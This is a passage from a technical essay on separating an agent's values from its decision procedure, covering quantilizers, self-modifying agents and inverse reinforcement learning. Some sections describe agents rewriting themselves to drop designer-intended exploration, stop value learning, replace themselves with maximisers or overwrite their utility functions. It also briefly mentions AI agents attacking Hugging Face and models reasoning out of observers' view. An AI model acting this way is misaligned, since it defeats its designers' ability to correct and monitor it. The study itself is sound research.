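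Armstrong's inequality also assumes that the successor maximises expected utility. A bounded satisficer can build only a bounded successor, which might search widely and take whatever scores highest by its own flawed estimates. A satisficer that knew about the optimiser's curse would therefore have a good reason to keep searching modestly, but it would do so as a means to its goal.

Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. The entry also describes "meliorizing" this way, in which an agent keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. Turner's sketch of a diamond-valuing program improves its plans in roughly this way. Satisficers can also be wasteful. If the standard is an expected utility of 0.95 and the agent has found a policy worth 0.98, it would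 accept about a 3% chance of getting nothing, because the expected utility would still be 0.95. According to Arbital, finding a reflectively stable procedure that suits bounded agents is an open problem.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative to maximising, which MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer has a utility function, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution b, which gives each action a probability. For example, b(a) might be the probability that a person would take action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, as measured by b. If the cut-off falls neatly between two actions, the probability that it chooses a is

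P(a) = b(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

Suppose b gives equal probability to each of the six bundles that fit in the bag. An agent that drew from b would get an average utility of about 7.8. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 chooses between the best two bundles, D alone and B with C, and gets 12 on average. If q is 1/6, it always packs B and C.

A quantilizer is meant to limit the harm if its utility function leaves something out. Suppose item D is poisonous but the utility function ignores this. Drawing from b puts D in the bag one time in six, while the quantilizer with q = 1/3 packs it three times as often, or half the time. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under b, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that satisfies this limit.

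A quantilizer won't necessarily preserve its own q. Suppose one with q = 1/3 must choose its successor's q, and its base distribution gives equal probabilities to 1, 1/3 and 1/6. In the bag problem, these successors would average about 7.8, 12 and 14. Only the successor with q = 1/6 is in the top third, and it always takes the best bundle, so the quantilizer replaces itself with a maximiser. It would also rank highly a successor whose base distribution favoured B and C.

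The base distribution can prevent this if it makes such changes unlikely. MIRI points out that although maximising is a good way to satisfice, it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution makes delegating to a maximiser very unlikely, a quantilizer will tend to avoid it, however high its expected utility. Some risk remains unless the base probability is zero. Suppose b gives delegation a probability of one in a million and q is 1/100. The quantilizer may then delegate with a probability of one in 10,000 per decision, which adds up to almost 10% over 1,000 decisions. If b is based on what people do, the probability might be much higher, because programmers often write optimisation software.

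If q survives, that is because the designer chose a base distribution in which changing q is unusual. The designer valued caution, but the quantilizer's utility function gives it no preference for staying cautious.

### Perfectly rational agents

Everitt and colleagues examined Omohundro's argument mathematically. At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy, or the utility function, that it will use next. It gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor of γ < 1 per step.

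"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" shows that an agent can maximise perfectly and still lose its goals, depending on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to adopt a function that gives everything a 1. In the paper's example, an agent that plays chess by typing moves discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function, so it no longer needs to win. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts that it will keep following its present policy, whatever changes it makes. It is therefore indifferent to changes in itself and may seriously damage itself by accident.

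A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how each change would affect its behaviour. It rejects the chess command because its future self would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later adopts is just as good by its original utility function:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

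Here h is the history up to step t, π₁ is the original policy and πₜ is the policy in use at step t. Q₁ is the expected utility of an action under the original utility function, with later steps discounted. The proof works one step at a time. Adopting a policy that would do worse than the original after some possible observation would not be optimal, because the agent would do better by keeping the original.

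Omohundro's argument therefore holds for realistic agents, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent's behaviour will remain as good by its original utility function, not that the agent will keep that function. An agent that cares about total value could adopt the 8-4-2-1 values if it were certain that every future bag would hold 11, because maximising those values would still lead it to pack A and B, for the best possible total of 16. It can also change its procedure as long as the results are no worse. Everitt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since some changes save computing time. They mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", an agent that rewrites its code only when it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility.

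Realistic agents may also remove procedures that their designers wanted them to keep. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions occasionally, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. The agent estimates that these experiments usually lower expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop them. Similarly, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want may stop learning in order to preserve its current function. The designers saw that function as a provisional estimate, but the agent judges every change by it.

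### Agents that make mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to study imperfect agents. (They add that the equation above holds with probability 1, but not in every possible case.) They considered four kinds of imperfection and worked out how much future utility an agent that can rewrite itself could lose through each. The table applies their formulas with a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of 0.1. At that discount factor, the most utility an agent can expect from any step onwards is 10.

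| Imperfection | Upper limit on the loss | Can the loss grow over time? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are up to 0.1 worse than the best | 0.1 at first, 10 by step 45 | yes |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to 0.1 at each step | 2 | no |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to 0.1 | about 9.5 | no |
| It discounts the future too heavily | depends on the correct discount factor | no |

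Only imperfect optimisation can cause losses that grow over time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimises that function as well as it can, and never accepts a successor that it expects to do worse. The same is true of agents with wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Their losses can be large, since an agent with wrong probabilities could lose almost everything from the first step, but rewriting themselves doesn't add to those losses.

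An imperfect optimiser may choose a successor that is almost as good as the best, and discounting makes distant disasters look small. Seen from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. If the agent's whole future is within ε of the best at the start, then

loss at step t ≤ min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

Their example shows that the limit is nearly exact. An agent has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and at each step it replaces its policy with the next in a series. With the numbers in the table, the first 44 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action, so the agent gets nothing from step 45 onwards. At the start, that loss counts as 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which means the agent's choices are within 0.1 of the best.

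Tětek and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and that they don't expect every imperfect agent to decline like this. Almost nothing has gone wrong when judged from the start by the agent's own discounted standard. But the decline matters to someone who cares about the distant future and added the discount only to make the problem easier to compute.

The conclusion that the ability to rewrite itself can make an imperfect optimiser much worse depends on what one assumes about agents without that ability. A single policy could also prescribe 44 good actions followed by bad ones forever. An agent that can't rewrite itself avoids this decline only if its choices stay within ε of the best at every step. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed program whose errors stay the same size, but the successors of an agent that rewrites itself may be different programs with larger errors.

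### Why keeping something is not the same as valuing it

A bounded agent may therefore fail to preserve its values, just as it may fail to find the best bundle. The kind person who adopted the single aim of maximising total happiness may have lost her other commitments this way. If she would have rejected the change had she foreseen the terrible things she would do, giving up those commitments doesn't show that she never valued them.

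Agents also give up things they value in exchange for something else. Someone who loves wine might take a pill that removed her taste for it if she thought this would help her live longer. So when we ask whether an agent would keep a feature, we should assume that losing it would bring no other benefits or harms.

Conversely, an agent may preserve features that it doesn't value. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. Yudkowsky says an agent would preserve its prior probabilities, which it holds before seeing any evidence, for a similar reason. An AI system that is bad at poker will probably correct this as it improves itself, but it won't correct a strange prior in the same way, because it uses that prior to judge every possible successor.

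Suppose Ann's prior probability for rain is 1/2, and she considers a successor whose prior is 1/4. She expects the successor to buy the wrong tickets, so she rejects it. She would protect her prior as carefully as her desire for money, but we wouldn't say that she *values* thinking that rain is likely. Yudkowsky believes the same applies to some decision theories, which are rules for evaluating acts. In a comment on his article, Paul Christiano suggested building a system that defers to the judgements people would reach on reflection. That system might readily give up its prior for whichever one people would endorse.

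An agent keeps some procedures because it can't replace them or because changing them is too much trouble. A Gödel machine might run a slow program for centuries because it couldn't prove that a faster one was better.

The answer can also depend on when the agent gets the chance to change. Turner's man with the holiday home might remove his anger if he got the chance while elsewhere, but remove his patience if he got the chance while in the house, so we can't learn from his choice which attitude represents his real values.

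Asking why an agent would refuse a change is therefore more informative. Gandhi and Ann refuse because they expect bad results, which shows that they care about those results. If the value-per-weight agent understood that checking every bundle would get it B and C with no other effects, and still refused, it would have to care about something besides the total, just as the crossword solver cares about more than a completed grid.

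## How well evidence can tell values from procedure

An observer usually has only a record of an agent's choices, because she can seldom give it unlimited computing power or let it rewrite itself and see what it keeps. She must therefore assume something about how it made those choices. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume a particular planner and look for the reward function that best explains the record. How much they learn about the agent's values depends on how inaccurate the planner can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable.

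### Exponential choice

The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, on which an agent chooses option x with probability

P(x) = e^(βU(x)) / Z

This is Ortega and Braun's formula for deliberation that uses resources, with a default that gives every option the same probability. Here, however, β measures only how reliably the agent picks good options, and a β of zero means it chooses at random. If a choice has later consequences, researchers replace U(x) with the total reward the agent can expect if it chooses x and acts optimally afterwards.

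An observer can run the formula backwards. Dividing the probabilities of two options and taking logarithms gives

U(x) − U(y) = (1/β) log( P(x)/P(y) )

The option that the agent chooses more often therefore always gets the higher inferred utility. This inference is sensible if the agent makes random mistakes, such as a shopper occasionally misreading a price.

The inference goes wrong if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Whenever the bag holds 10, the value-per-weight agent takes A, worth 9, although B and C together are worth 14. Suppose an observer considers only these two bundles and starts with two equally likely hypotheses. The true one is that the agent values B and C together at 5 more than A, and the false one is that it values A at 5 more. If she assumes that β is 0.2, the agent should take A 27% of the time on the true hypothesis and 73% of the time on the false one.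 Each bag therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by about 2.7. After ten bags, she gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the agent prefers A. If she assumes a noisier agent, these odds grow more slowly, but they still grow with every bag.

The exponential formula also doesn't account for how hard an option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when it can easily find a way to both. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. The formula can't explain the change, because the value of each route is unchanged. An observer who realised that the agent searches only a few steps ahead could help it by telling it which way to turn first.

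Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who assumes instead that she gives too much weight to immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a helper acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

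However, a known bias can reveal more about an agent's preferences than perfect rationality would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie in opposite directions near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

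### Early attempts to infer both parts

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their weakness for immediate rewards. They modelled this weakness by dividing the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but changes her mind when the smaller one becomes available. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does.

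Evans and colleagues simulated a town with two agents, Alice and Beth. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation. The researchers wrote a program that considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and calculates how probable each is given the route. A single route often has several good explanations. Beth's route would also make sense if she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop was closed.

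In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. Of 50 people who judged the same three trips, 54% chose the café (margin of error 7 percentage points). That is close to an even split, so it only weakly supports the program. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

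The line between values and procedure is also built into their program. "Preferring the café" means giving it a higher utility before discounting, so the pull of a nearby doughnut counts as part of how Alice chooses. Someone who thought this pull was one of Alice's desires could accept all the program's calculations and still disagree about what she wants.

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate the agent's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the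 rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested these methods on twelve simulated agents in small mazes. The agents included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and naive and sophisticated discounters. Each kind had two versions, one that chose its best action and a noisier one that followed the exponential formula. The researchers scored an inferred reward function by planning the best route according to it and measuring how much of the possible true reward that route earned. They also moved the walls and tested how often each method predicted an agent's actions in the changed maze.

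| How the observer gets the planner | Reward earned, average of all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on exponential choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
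| Learned with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation of a near-optimal plan | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the agent's planner worked better than assuming a wrong one. But a neural network is an imprecise planner, and when the agent was optimal, this imprecision lost more reward than learning the planner gained. The prediction scores are low partly because several actions are often equally good.

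The method that started without assuming the agent was competent predicted the optimal agent's actions best, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It could fit the behaviour as well with the wrong rewards as with the right ones, because its model of the agent's planning could compensate for the error. The exact calculation inferred nearly perfect rewards but predicted actions poorly. An observer therefore can't tell whether she has understood an agent's values from how well she predicts its actions, even in situations she hasn't seen before. These were simulated agents in simple mazes, and each had the same bias throughout, which is unlikely to be true of people.

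### Inferring how far an agent searches

Jacob and colleagues replaced random error with an explicit limit on search. Their method applies to any procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time, such as Russell and Subramanian's doubling program. The number of steps is the agent's budget. Running the procedure once for 20 steps also shows what it would have chosen after 1, 2 or 10, so considering every smaller budget takes hardly any extra computation. The observer looks for the rewards and the range of budgets that together make the recorded choices most probable.

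Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents in a maze with five exits of different worth. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps to look ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a method that assumed exponential choice. The inferred β hardly differed between the agent that looked one step ahead and the one that looked twenty. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards, so the observer learned more about the procedure than about the values. But the test was easy, because the simulated agents searched exactly as the method assumed.

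They then tested the method on people, using 948 online games in which a speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch looks more purple. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. The inferred budgets suggested that the least successful pairs described colours literally, while more successful pairs sometimes thought about the listener. But the method was only about as accurate as exponential choice at identifying the intended colour. With a separate budget for each level of skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for exponential choice. With a separate budget for each level of difficulty, it did slightly worse than exponential choice.

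In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The method predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated human moves without searching and about 43.8% for the best competing method that searched.

The chess results are weak evidence about players' values, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wants to win and estimated the worth of positions beforehand from about six million moves. On this assumption, someone who plays an unsound sacrifice because she enjoys wild positions looks like someone who didn't search far enough.

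### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes an observer can make about an agent's planner and still infer a usable reward function. They suppose that she sees the agent's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the planner she assumes. They then test whether that reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

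If she assumes exponential choice, she finds the correct best policies exactly when the agent takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. This is because the backwards formula always ranks the most frequent choice highest. The agent's errors don't have to follow the exponential formula. The value-per-weight agent doesn't meet the condition because its usual choice isn't the best one.

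An observer can identify an agent's best policy and still get the rest of the ranking wrong. Suppose an agent takes B with C 60% of the time, A 30% and D 10%. The observer correctly infers that B with C is best, but also infers that A is better than D, although the agent values A at 9 and D at 10. If she shops for the agent and B has run out, she will bring back A instead of D. Skalse and Abate prove that she can rely on the whole ranking only if the agent chooses exponentially and her only mistake is about β.

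An observer who assumes that the agent always chooses optimally can't rely on the preferences she infers if she is wrong about the planner in any way. For example, if the agent sometimes slips, she has to conclude that the slip and the usual choice are equally good. A third common assumption is that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. Under this assumption, she can still rely on the complete ranking she infers if she is wrong only about the size of the bonus, but not if she makes any other mistake about the planner.

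If the observer knows the agent's whole policy, a wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred utilities. For example, if she assumes a β half as large as the true one, she infers utilities twice as large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to extend its guarantees to people who are noisier or steadier than the observer thinks. When she has only a few demonstrations, β also determines how strongly each one affects her conclusions. In experiments reported in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an inference method with little data did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than it really was.

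Mistakes about how the agent discounts the future are more dangerous. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 90 for entering a room and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the next step's rewards at 0.9 times the present step's, so the two cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0). The agent behaves as if neither existed, so an observer who assumes this factor can't rule them out. But if the true factor is 0.91, these rewards make entering the room worth −1. Rewards a thousand times larger would make it worth −1,000, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about. An observer who included them would advise the agent to give up almost anything to avoid the room.

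Inferred values can be far from correct even when the assumed discount factor is almost correct, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. They show this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the true and inferred functions can be about 0.5, at which point the two are almost unrelated. An error about what the agent's actions lead to can have the same effect, however small it is.

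Small errors in recording the policy can hide which option an agent prefers. If β is 1 and one option is better than another by 0.001, the agent chooses it 50.025% of the time. An observer would need more than ten million choices to tell this reliably from the reverse preference. If the observer got the preference backwards, an agent that chooses almost at random because it hardly cares would lose little, but one that cares a great deal and is very bad at choosing could lose a lot.

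These are worst cases. Few observers would believe that an agent's reward function gives a reward of 90,000 for entering a room and a penalty of 100,000 for leaving it, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such functions could avoid some of the problems. But the observer must then be sure that she hasn't ruled out the true reward function.

### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Some recent work assumes less about how well the agent chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning a task, such as a beginner who makes the same mistake for weeks and then stops. It assumes either that the learner's choices converge to the exponential formula or that the learner's "regret", its average loss compared with the best fixed strategy, shrinks to zero. It proves that some methods can then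 infer the learner's rewards to a guaranteed standard, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. This helps with temporary mistakes, but the value-per-weight agent never improves, so its regret never shrinks to zero.

Another approach gives each kind of error its own parameter. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one β for how well someone chooses a plan and another for how well they carry it out. An observer can then recognise that a cook who spills the flour has chosen a sensible recipe. The model still treats better options as more likely at both stages, so a cook who always picks the wrong recipe would mislead the observer.

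An observer who already knows an agent's values can also infer its beliefs from its choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose the agent wants as many cures as possible. It believes that treatment X cures 90% of patients with a certain gene and nobody else, and that treatment Y cures 60% of patients without the gene and nobody with it. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the gene and tells the agent each new share. The agent switches from Y to X when the share passes 40%, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. The experimenter can work out from the switch that the agent thinks X is one and a half times as effective as Y.

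Richens and Everitt proved that, in simple decisions like this one, enough of these experiments reveal approximately what the agent believes about cause and effect. But the experimenter must know the agent's utility function, and the agent must choose almost optimally in every experiment. An agent that thought the treatments equally effective but cared one and a half times as much about patients with the gene would switch at the same point. If the agent chose by a crude rule, the switch might not reveal its beliefs or its values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an observer who is unsure how an agent pictures the world may be able to say only which actions it might take in a new setting.

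### Evidence beyond choices

Because choices depend on so many unknowns, Skalse and Abate recommend combining data about choices with other data. The time an agent takes could be one source. When the bag holds 11, the value-per-weight agent and the agent that checks every bundle both pack A and B. But on long lists, checking every bundle takes far longer than sorting by ratio. Timing the agents on such lists would therefore distinguish them and help to predict what they will do when the bag holds 10.

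This assumes that the time goes into the decision, not into daydreaming or double-checking, and that the observer knows roughly how long each step takes. Response times can also show what an agent compares. If it slows down when two ratios are close but not when two totals are, it is probably comparing ratios, though it might be using them only as a means to a high total.

A more active test is to change how long the agent has to choose. Jacob and colleagues' chess players seemed to search further when they had longer to think, which is what we would expect if time affects their procedure but not their aims. An observer has to assume that aims stay constant in order to separate the two, but they may not. A player may want to win a slow tournament game and to have fun in a one-minute game. Even if her aims are constant, comparing her fast and slow choices reveals only the mistakes she avoids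 when she has more time. The value-per-weight agent makes the same choice however long it has, so by this test its mistake looks like a preference.

Looking inside an agent can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well, as with the two programs for Alice's poker hand. It especially helps predict what the agent will do in unfamiliar situations, because the observer can follow the program step by step. To learn the agent's values, she must also assume she has correctly identified what its internal parts represent, and she needs a rule for which of them count as values. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't meet these requirements, because it recovers beliefs from an agent's responses without showing where, or whether, the agent stores them.

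With language models, the main evidence of this kind is the text a model writes while reasoning. According to Levine, people often have no other way to understand how such a system reached a decision. Researchers investigating a July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Using this text as evidence assumes that it reflects the computation that produced the action. Levine adds that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. An observer also cannot infer a model's goals directly from the rewards its developers used in training, because trained systems often pursue something else, especially in situations unlike those they trained in.

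An agent's own corrections are the most direct evidence of what it values. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, everyone who saw the gambles combined chose the better pair, which suggests that those who picked the worse pair had overlooked something. If the value-per-weight agent saw both bundles and said it would rather have had B and C, we would have good reason to treat its usual choice as a mistake.

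To use a correction this way, we must assume that the later judgement has more authority than the earlier choice, and that our question didn't create the preference it was meant to uncover. Neither assumption is safe for the would-be emigrant, whose answer may depend on whether her parents or a journalist asks her. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Her record of smoking is a much better guide than her regret to whether she will smoke tomorrow, but a friend who went by that record would buy her cigarettes instead of helping her to quit as she wishes.
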